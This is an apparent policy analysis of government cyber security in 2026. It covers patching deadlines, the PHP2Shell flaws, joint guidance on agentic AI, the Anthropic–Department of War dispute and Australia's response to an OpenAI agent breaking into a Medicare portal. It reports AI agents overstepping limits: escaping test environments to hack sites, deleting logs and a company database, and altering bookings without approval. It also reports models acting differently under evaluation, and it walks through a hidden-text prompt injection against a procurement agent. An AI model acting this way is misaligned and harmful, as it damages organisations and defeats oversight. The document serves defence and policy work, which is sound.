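The forensic check is included because a patch fixes a vulnerability but does not remove attackers who have already used it to get in. These deadlines are maximums, and they change with the circumstances. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency can alter its deadline by taking a system off the internet.

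The ranking lets agencies postpone minor repairs to make urgent ones quickly, which matters when flaws appear faster than staff can fix them. But the law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that agencies may lack the information to answer some of the questions. It adds that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them or flaws that have no patch.

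The directive also scores each flaw separately. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers with AI can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, so it wants flaws of every severity patched in internet-facing services. Under the American ranking, an exposed flaw that gives only partial control can wait 60 days if attackers cannot automate its exploitation and CISA has not listed it. That wait is riskier when an agent can easily try many combinations of flaws.

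### One flaw through the ranking

In October, agencies had to deal with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The flaws, which security researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password.

OpenAI and the security company Calif each reported flaws privately in August, and PHP's developers prepared a fix in confidence, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Details leaked on 20 October, and the fix came out the next day as planned.

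A public web server that runs PHP, for example, is exposed, and an attacker could gain total control of it. The flaws were not yet in the KEV catalogue on 21 October, so the agency's deadline would have depended on whether attackers could automate the attack. The agency would have had three days from the fix, until 24 October, if they could, and 14 days, until 4 November, if they could not.

Whether attackers could automate the attack was debatable. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that PHP's security team had seen a demonstration in which a single request, with no login, triggered the attack on one common setup. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that the security company CrowdStrike thought attackers would have to adapt their code to each target's version and software. Two competent agencies could have disagreed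 and set deadlines 11 days apart. FedRAMP removes this discretion for cloud suppliers by requiring them to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the suppliers have evidence otherwise.

CISA settled the matter on 26 October by adding both flaws to the catalogue. The deadline for an exposed server then became three days, with a forensic check, whichever answer the agency had given. The full timetable was not yet in force, so the earlier dates are only illustrative, but the listing gave federal civilian agencies a real deadline of 29 October. For a server with no public exposure, the deadline would have changed from 60 days or the next major upgrade to either 14 days or three days with a forensic check.

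### Which controls would have stopped the Medicare break-in

The agent entered the Medicare portal through a flaw in the portal's public reporting page. Faster patching would have helped only if a patch existed. If the flaw was in code written specifically for the portal, no outside vendor would have issued a patch, and a catalogue like CISA's would not have listed the flaw.

Other familiar measures look more useful. Moving the old portal's data to a newer site before June, rather than afterwards, would have removed the opening. ASD advises organisations to apply least privilege to the accounts behind public websites, giving them only the access they need. That might have stopped the agent from creating its test file, but it would have been less effective at stopping the agent from reading files, because a web server generally has to read its own program files to work. Separation between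 systems was already in place and probably helped most, because the portal did not hold patients' records.

Better testing might have found the flaw first. Services Australia's specialists confirmed it a day after they began testing. They had OpenAI's description to guide them, and a search without it would have taken longer, but ordinary penetration testing could clearly have found the flaw. The case therefore supports the claim that known measures would have prevented or limited the break-in, but it gives much less support to the emphasis on patching.

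### Agencies' record on the basics

The argument for ordinary duties depends on agencies carrying them out, and many Australian agencies do not, as the 22 per cent result on the Essential Eight showed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* says 92 per cent reported effective compliance overall in the separate PSPF assessment. The Australian Department of Home Affairs says agencies complete that assessment themselves each year. In past reviews, however, the Australian National Audit Office has found shortcomings in how agencies patch software and switch off risky functions, according to iTnews.

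Supporters of the view can answer that poor compliance does not make the rules wrong. New duties would fall on the same overstretched security teams, and an agency that cannot patch a web server is unlikely to cope with a more elaborate scheme for AI. That is a good reason to put the basics first, but it does not show that repeating the existing rules will be enough, because agencies already break them and an advisory without money, deadlines or consequences adds little.

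The American directive goes further on this point by requiring agencies to keep their systems open to CISA's scans and confirm each quarter which internet addresses and domain names they have exposed, so CISA does not depend entirely on what agencies report. FedRAMP will also withdraw certification from cloud suppliers that do not follow its corresponding rules by 7 March 2027.

However, state and local governments, which also appear in the November alert, may treat the directive as advice. A CISA official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the agency could only encourage them to follow it.

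### When patching is too slow

The PHP flaws severely tested a strategy based on speed. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the ten hours before the public announcement, when most website owners did not yet know they had anything to fix. The count reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions, according to Cloudflare's chief executive in The Journal's *Websites around the world go dark after critical security flaws exposed*.

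Attempted attacks do not always succeed. CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October, and CISA and Australia's cyber security centre had both at first reported no known exploitation. By 26 October, though, CISA had enough evidence of active exploitation to list the flaws. A three-day deadline may have been fast enough for many servers, but agencies could not have known that in advance.

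Many governments took sites offline because of the PHP vulnerability. Dutch and Finnish agencies did so before a fix existed, according to *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Geo News reports that the sites of the Paris police headquarters, Belgium's foreign ministry and DigiD, the Dutch digital identity service, also went offline. In Australia, the sites of the Bureau of Statistics and Jobs and Skills Australia went down briefly. A spokesperson for Tony Burke, the Minister for Cybersecurity, attributed the outages to work on the vulnerability, according to Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026).

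These shutdowns partly fit the view, because disconnecting a vulnerable system is a standard measure and ASD had asked boards to accept short outages for this purpose. They also show that the governments concerned judged patching alone to be too slow. Disconnection is usually more disruptive than patching, since people may be unable to log in to services that rely on a digital identity service when it goes offline.

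GovCMS, which hosts many large Australian government websites, found a better compromise. It blocked direct access to its servers but kept stored copies of public pages available, according to VOV's Vietnamese report *Nhiều trang web của chính quyền Australia tê liệt*. This works well for pages that people only read, but it doesn't help with applications, payments or databases that have to answer queries.

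Outdated software made the problem worse. CISA told organisations still running PHP 8.1 or earlier to take those systems offline until they could patch or update them, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. PHP's security team issued emergency fixes for some of these versions, but an agency that had already replaced its old systems would have found it much easier to respond.

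October was also a fairly favourable case, because the people who found the flaws reported them and developers had about two months to prepare. Emergencies like this may become more common, because the number of vulnerabilities found in 2026 is on course to be roughly double the previous record. Research by the security company Elastic, cited by MeriTalk, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic sells automated defences and so has an interest in this conclusion, but even a one-day patching deadline would not help an agency that had already been breached. Such an agency needs measures that work without advance knowledge of the flaw, such as separated networks and limited permissions. These are ordinary duties too, and they may deserve more of the effort that now goes into patching.

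### Whether agencies need frontier models

Australia's claim that agencies can stay protected without the most advanced models is plausible for much of their security work. Installing a PHP update, closing an unused account or removing an old server from the internet does not require AI. Buying sophisticated tools before fixing the basics is also risky, and iTnews reports that ASD has warned that poorly implemented AI can make an organisation less secure.

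The claim is harder to defend when applied to finding flaws. The companies that uncovered the PHP flaws used models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a blog post quoted by Information Age, researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google's parent, wrote that the exploit was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the bugs for two years and left them unfixed because nobody had a practical way to exploit them. If that is right, AI can make a harmless old bug dangerous, and no agency could have patched it sooner.

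Agencies that run PHP did not need a frontier model, because others found the flaws and supplied the fix. Software written for a single government website gets no such help. Its owner may be the only defender with a reason to examine it. In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent working on a research question was the first known party to find the hole. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider using AI to check code they build for internet-facing services, but as a medium-term step, which may be too late for old, custom-built websites.

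Government practice already goes beyond the advisory's wording. In April, before the advisory appeared, ASD recommended using frontier models to find and fix flaws in software before it goes into use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre adopted report on frontier models* (2026). New Zealand's cyber centre, the NCSC, says in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* that it is accessing frontier models itself. Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reports that ASD also welcomed the Australian government's inclusion in Project Glasswing, a programme run by the AI developer Anthropic.

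Ministers have used more traditional language. When ASD published its annual threat report on 27 October, Marles said that malicious actors were using AI to find vulnerabilities and urged Australians to update their computers and "harden their systems", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*. Finding the flaws before attackers do would require more, including enough skilled staff to confirm a model's findings and make the repairs.

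It would also require dependable access. Australia lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. A commentator in Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI* warned that any process relying on a model that others can revoke could break without notice. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* argues that access may come to depend on negotiation between governments. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends seeking the same capability the United States has at home.

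The interruption is a reason to keep basic defences independent of any one model, as the advisory does. It is also a reason to make a central body such as ASD responsible for securing access and testing the government's own code, because a small department could do neither well.

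## The view that a government's own agents should be treated as insiders that may misbehave

Some security specialists want government agencies to treat their own AI agents as an insider threat, the risk that someone or something with legitimate access harms an organisation, on purpose or not. Patches and firewalls keep out intruders, but an agency's own agent doesn't need to break in because officials have already given it an account. Organisations manage insider risk among staff by limiting each person's access to what the job requires, keeping records, asking for a second signature on serious decisions, and being ready to withdraw access at short notice. These specialists think agencies should apply the same controls to agents, and more strictly, because an agent works faster than a clerk and a stranger's email can redirect it.

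### What the joint guidance recommends

The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is a detailed official version of this approach. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It is voluntary and addresses companies and operators of critical infrastructure as well as governments.

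The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies say, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and should put reversibility and limiting damage ahead of efficiency.

This advice comes late for some readers. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure, where they support mission-critical work. An organisation that already relies on agents for such work can still follow the advice on rolling back an agent's autonomy after failures, but it will find that harder than starting small.

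The agencies agree with much of the case for ordinary security duties. They want organisations to handle AI within their existing cyber security frameworks, and they refer readers to established standards such as the zero trust architecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But they disagree about how well those frameworks fit agents. They write that tools and standards for securing agents are immature, and that controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents.

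### Five kinds of risk

The guidance divides the risks into five kinds but arranges its recommendations by stage, from design to daily operation. The table matches the risks to the recommended practices, though many practices help with more than one risk.

| Risk | An example from the guidance | Practices that help |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings, not only those of the person using it | Minimum permissions, a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials |
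| Design and configuration | A customer support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an outdated approval | A fresh check for each request, separation between agents, vetting of outside components |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts | Firm limits that the agent cannot override, adversarial testing, human approval for high-impact actions |
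| Structure | One agent produces false information and other agents accept it as true | Approved lists of tools, checks on outputs, limits on the resources an agent can use |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, it goes wrong, and nobody can tell which of them caused the error | Unified logs, a named owner for the risk, regular audits |

Most of these problems also occur in conventional software. The main exception is behaviour, because an agent can do harm even when every component works as designed and no attacker is involved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave an example. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. The stakes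 were low, but an agent that a benefits office told to clear a backlog could take a similar shortcut by closing the difficult applications.

Another example in the guidance combines bad behaviour with excessive permissions. A company gives an agent wide access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The employee could not have deleted them directly, but the agent could, and the system did not check whether the employee had the authority to request it.

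The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities or given false information. An agency therefore cannot rely on good test results alone, and needs limits that hold even if the agent behaves worse in use than in testing.

### A procurement agent with its own identity

In the guidance's fullest example of a privilege failure, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. It gives the agent broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the agent's decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security engineers call this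 a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker with little access tricks a program with more access into acting for them.

The scenario shows only the failure, but the guidance's practices are specific enough to design a safer version. The first change would be to have the agent prepare payments and a person approve them, because spending public money is not a low-risk task.

Suppose a supplier emails a department an invoice for $4,000 worth of office chairs.

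**Identity.** The agent has its own identity and cryptographic key, and a registry of approved agents records its role. The finance system refuses any agent or key that is not in the registry, and it can distinguish the agent's requests from those of staff.

The agent receives a credential that covers only this invoice and expires when the job is finished. A central service checks each request as it arrives, so an approval from last month cannot authorise an action today. The agent cannot widen its own permissions.

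**Reading and writing.** For this job the agent may read the invoice, the matching purchase order and the supplier's record. It may write a draft reply and a proposed payment. It cannot edit bank details, contracts or logs, and it can use only tools on an approved list. The department could also have one agent read the supplier's email and another prepare the payment, with only the invoice number, date and amount passing between them. An instruction hidden in the email would then be less likely to reach the agent that prepares the payment.

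A procurement officer must approve the payment. Deleting records or sending data outside the department's network also requires human approval. The people who design or run the system decide which actions need approval, and the agent cannot skip approval because it judges a case to be minor.

The system logs the prompts, the tools the agent used, the documents it retrieved, its decisions and any change to its permissions. A separate monitoring system compares the agent's account of its work with the other records. American agencies must also consider the law on government records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how to decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records, and an agency should decide this before deleting logs to save space.

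**Switching off.** In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to consider mechanisms that interrupt or halt an agent. The surest one here is to remove the agent's key from the registry and cancel its credential. The finance system will then reject any further steps the model proposes, even if the model ignores an instruction to stop. Payments it has already proposed remain unpaid until a person approves them.

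### The same agent on a borrowed account

A department in a hurry might skip all this and let the agent log in as the procurement officer. The officer can read the whole procurement mailbox, open any contract, edit suppliers' details and approve payments up to a limit, and stays logged in all day. A sensible officer uses only a fraction of this access on any one invoice, but the agent would have the same access without the officer's sense of which actions would be unusual.

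An attacker now emails an invoice with a paragraph in white text on a white background. A person would not see the paragraph, but the agent reads it with the rest of the invoice. In it, the attacker claims that a regular supplier has changed banks and tells the agent to update the supplier's record, pay its outstanding invoices, send copies of current contracts to an outside address and delete the email.

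The model might ignore this, or a filter might catch it, but the agencies say input controls only partially mitigate such attacks. The table shows what would happen if the agent followed the instructions.

| Hidden instruction | Agent with its own limited identity | Agent using the officer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Change the supplier's bank details | The finance system refuses | The change goes through |
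| Pay the outstanding invoices | The agent cannot open them or approve a payment | The agent pays them, up to the officer's limit |
| Send contracts to an outside address | The agent cannot open the contracts | The agent can send whatever the officer can read |
| Delete the email | The mail system refuses | The email disappears from the mailbox |
| Inflate the amount on the current invoice | The agent can propose the wrong amount, and the officer may notice | The agent can propose and approve the wrong amount |

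The last row shows a weakness that limited permissions do not fix. The officer's approval protects the department only if the officer compares the proposed payment with the order, and someone who approves 200 payments a day may stop checking. Comparing the two amounts automatically would be more reliable for this check.

The borrowed account also complicates an investigation. The logs would attribute the change of bank details to the officer, so investigators might begin by questioning an innocent employee. To stop the agent quickly, the department would have to lock the officer out as well.

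Dividing duties among staff, an old precaution against fraud, would limit the damage. If one employee can change a supplier's bank details and only another can approve payments, no single account can do both, whether a person or an agent is using it. This supports the insider comparison, since a control designed for dishonest clerks also works on a manipulated agent.

### Whether software can be an insider

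One objection is that an agent is not an insider in any useful sense, because the methods used to manage human insiders make no sense for software. Those methods depend partly on people having grievances, debts and careers. Managers look for changes in behaviour, take care over dismissals and rely on the fear of punishment.

CISA's Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, updated on 9 September 2026 for the first time since 2020, fits the objection fairly well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the guide is for security and human resources staff, and the new material covers remote work, visitor screening and difficult dismissals. Its AI section covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that this section omits the risk from AI systems that have access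 themselves. Yet CISA had put its name to the May guidance, which describes how an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat.

CISA's definition of an insider threat is broader than its guide. *Defining Insider Threats* describes the threat that an insider will use "his or her" authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". The pronouns refer to a person, but the rest of the definition does not require a motive, so it covers an employee who emails a confidential file to the wrong address.

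Several security executives told SecureWorld that the insider category should include agents. Rex Booth of SailPoint said that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust added that agents with broad permissions can exceed their intended scope without any human intending it. Both companies sell access-management products, so they benefit if customers see agents this way. The point about credentials is still correct, and the borrowed account described above is an example.

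The comparison with human insiders is useful for deciding what an agent may access, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust the agent. An agency can build trust in an employee over years because people usually change slowly, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent over a weekend. The guidance recommends giving an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable, which makes sense only if the agency retests the agent after each model change and is ready to reduce its permissions.

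Running many copies of one agent adds another risk, because they may all respond to a hidden instruction in the same way, whereas ten clerks are unlikely to fall for the same trick in the same minute. Assessing the risk of one agent therefore doesn't cover the risk of running a hundred. Separating the copies and capping what they can do together would address this, but ordinary staff vetting has no equivalent measures.

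### What the restrictions cost

Tight permissions could also remove much of the reason for using an agent. The guidance describes agents as systems that can pursue "underspecified objectives", meaning nobody has to spell out each step. But least privilege requires someone to work out in advance what the task will need. If an agent has to stop whenever it needs another file, staff may find it quicker to do the work themselves.

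This objection has political support in Washington. When the White House (2025) released new policies on how agencies use and buy AI, a senior official said the policies would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and make agencies more efficient. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI.

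Supporters of restrictions can reply that the number of interruptions depends on where an agency puts its controls. The procurement agent can read the invoice, find the order, compare them and write the reply without asking anyone, and need a person's approval only before money leaves the department. If most of the officer's time goes on finding and comparing documents, the department keeps most of the benefit. An agency can also begin with narrow permissions and widen them once it has records of what the agent regularly needs. At PocketOS, where nobody had set such limits, an agent deleted the company's database and backups in a single step.

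The reply is weaker where the work is unpredictable, because the agency then has to accept either more risk or less help from the agent. For example, an agent investigating a fault in a large computer network cannot know beforehand which machines it will have to inspect. The agency could let it read widely but require approval for any change, though this is still dangerous if an attacker can get the agent to pass on what it reads.

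Cost is also a problem for small agencies, because a registry of agents, a check on every request and an independent monitoring system all take skilled staff to build and run. Some agencies would do better without an agent until a larger department can provide these controls as a shared service. The six cyber agencies also advise organisations to consider whether they could abolish a low-value process instead of automating it.

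More approvals do not always make a system safer, because people who have to confirm dozens of trivial actions soon confirm everything. An agency is better protected if it requires approval only for a few serious actions, such as making payments or deleting records, and blocks outright any other actions it does not want.

### What binds American agencies

The binding rules for American agencies come from FISMA and from the memoranda that OMB sends them.

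The White House's list of OMB memoranda includes two on AI from 3 April 2025, M-25-21 on agencies' use of AI and M-25-22 on its purchase. M-26-04, from 11 December 2025, adds conditions for buying language models, and M-26-14, from 22 May 2026, covers logging and network monitoring. As of 9 July 2026, none of the memoranda issued since the first two had "agents" in its title.

M-26-04 has a different purpose from the joint guidance. It promotes two principles for the models that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Kraus, 2025, *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*). Agencies must ask suppliers for documents on how they trained the model and reduced its risks, and on how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Suppliers must also provide rules for acceptable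 use and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

These documents could help a department choose a model for its procurement agent. They would help little with the borrowed account, because the department creates that problem after it buys the model. A model with excellent accuracy scores could still follow the hidden instruction and pay the attacker.

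M-26-04 also tells agencies to put its principles into new contracts and, where possible, to add them to existing ones. OMB could also use contract terms to require suppliers to support separate identities, short-lived credentials and complete logs. It would also need to instruct agencies to use these features, because the terms would bind suppliers, while the danger often comes from how agencies set up their own accounts.

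### Anthropic and the Department of War

An agency can limit what an AI agent can access, but it usually depends on a company to train the underlying model, update it and set the terms of use. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, decided that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a security risk. Their dispute began over a contract.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this language, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally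 determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days.

President Trump and Hegseth also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

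Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference between them. One, a section of the law on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it.

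On 27 August the California court, which called the government's evidence "slim", ruled for Anthropic under the first law and permanently barred the government from enforcing the designation. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

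The company lost under the second when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the main evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that FASCSA does not require a supplier to have hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that it does.

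There was less evidence of technical danger than the word "sabotage" suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to Mondaq, it also held that the designation was a response to the refused contract term, not to Anthropic's public statements, and that the department's failure to follow some required procedures made no difference.

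The department still has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who has planned around a tool needs to know that it will work. Limited permissions keep an agent from doing too much, so they would not address the department's fear that Claude would do too little.

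However, the majority's reasoning could apply to many other suppliers. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every frontier model, so if unpredictability justifies exclusion, the department could exclude any of them, including those from companies that accept any lawful use. If the refused contract term sets Anthropic apart, the department could have declined to renew the contract without calling the company a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now reach American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans.

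The FASCSA designation remained in force in late November. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

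Whatever the court decides, the department's next model will need the same controls as the last one, because a replacement from a more accommodating supplier could still follow a hidden instruction or take a harmful shortcut. A department that relies on agents for urgent work also needs a second supplier, or staff who can still do the work by hand, in case it loses access to a model, as Australia did in June.

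## The view that developers must be made answerable for their agents

Limited permissions and human approval protect an agency from the agents it chooses to run. They did not protect Services Australia from the agent that entered its Medicare portal in June, because the agency had never given that agent an account and did not know it existed. OpenAI had trained the model, set its task and let it use the internet. Some ministers and researchers conclude that the law should give developers the main duty to prevent such harm, and punish those that neglect it.

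### Who is best placed to prevent the harm

A long-standing principle in the economics of law is to hold liable whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply. When an agent is in training or testing, that is usually the developer. The developer chooses the task, the tools and the network connection, can watch the agent's steps and stop the run, and afterwards has the record of what the agent tried. The agency sees only the requests that reach its server, sometimes without any sign of who sent them.

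A developer that improves its test environment also protects every website its agents might visit, whereas an agency that repairs its server protects only itself. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed models that escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

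Developers have a weak incentive to be careful unless someone holds them to account. A company gets more realistic results by letting a research agent use the live internet, but the owners of any sites it attacks pay for much of the investigation and repair. Tony Burke, the Minister for Cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His gun comparison fits developers better than it did before the summer, because they now know that an agent stuck on a dull research question may attack the site that holds the answer.

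The argument is weaker when one company trains a model and somebody else runs it, as may have happened on the Environmental Protection Agency's site. A duty based on control would then fall on whoever operated the agent. OpenAI was both developer and operator in June, so the Medicare case does not show which of the two should be answerable.

### Australia's rapid review

The Australian government ordered a rapid review as soon as the break-in became public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review under the *Terms of Reference* it released on 24 September. Services Australia, ASD, the country's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator helped. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) also lists the Office of AI.

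The reviewers had to decide whether existing laws and procedures were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. Their terms of reference covered reporting rules, how information moves within government, what AI companies should disclose and how they should cooperate during an incident, whether current offences and penalties deter such incidents, and how agencies could strengthen their own networks. The review therefore covered the government's conduct as well as OpenAI's.

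On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the findings and the full report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age. That is plausible for passages that describe weaknesses in government systems, but withholding the rest leaves the public unable to check what ministers say about it. Information Age also reports that Deputy Prime Minister Marles said the review had found Australia's cyber defences to be very good already, which is hard to reconcile with a break-in that nobody in the government noticed. Services Australia and ASD also helped to review a response they had both taken part in, which is another reason to publish the findings.

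The recommendations create no new duties by themselves, and those aimed at AI companies depend on new laws. The reviewers want the government to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents, legal protection for people who report, and criminal penalties for serious misconduct.

Other recommendations concern government bodies, and ministers could carry out many of them without waiting for parliament. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) lists AI training for agency staff, stronger baseline defences and fewer systems exposed to the internet. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans should consider how AI could affect the hazards in those plans, and report by the end of 2026. The AI Safety Institute should work out what capacity it needs for technical research and model evaluation. The reviewers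 also urge the government to encourage frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia.

Much of the work that could begin immediately falls on the government. The crisis plans have a deadline, but the recommendation on company reporting has no start date.

### The six obligations

The reviewers had asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting. On the day it published their recommendations, the government went further and announced that reporting would be mandatory. It plans to do this through the Australian AI Standards, a set of rules that Albanese, Ayres and Charlton had already promised in *AI in Australia's interests*.

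The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six obligations for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly
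- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

The words "every stage of development" may matter most for government websites. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an experimental model in an internal test, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it.

Independent evaluation might have done less. An evaluator could measure how well a model finds security flaws without looking at how the company connects its test agents to the internet, which was a large part of the problem in June. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee on AI has proposed a broader check, in which evaluators would work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. They could ask why a research agent was able to send commands to a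 government server, and whether anyone was watching.

The obligation to publish a safety framework constrains a company only as much as the framework itself does. Unless the regulator can set minimum requirements, a company could make modest promises and keep all of them.

### The planned regulator and the AI Safety Institute

A new regulator would enforce the obligations and could impose "significant penalties". The government has not said how large they would be, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

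The AI Safety Institute, which sits within the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments and give the regulator technical advice. This would be a big change for the Institute. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 described it as an advisory body with A$30 million and no statutory powers. The plan also dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied on existing laws instead. The government has reversed its position on frontier companies in less than a year.

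If the two bodies are separate, companies may speak more freely to technical staff who do not set fines. But to hire people who can test the models, the Institute would have to compete with the companies that build them, some of the richest in the world. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for evaluators and incident investigators. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked. The parliamentary committee has recommended more money for the Institute.

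### What the government has decided

In early December 2026, the plan was still a commitment to legislate, and no AI company yet owed Australia any of the six obligations. The government had firmly committed to some parts of the plan but was only considering others.

| Part of the plan | Decided | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations on frontier AI companies | The government will legislate all six | Which companies count as frontier companies |
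| Regulator | A new body will enforce the obligations with penalties | The size of the penalties, and whether directors could face them |
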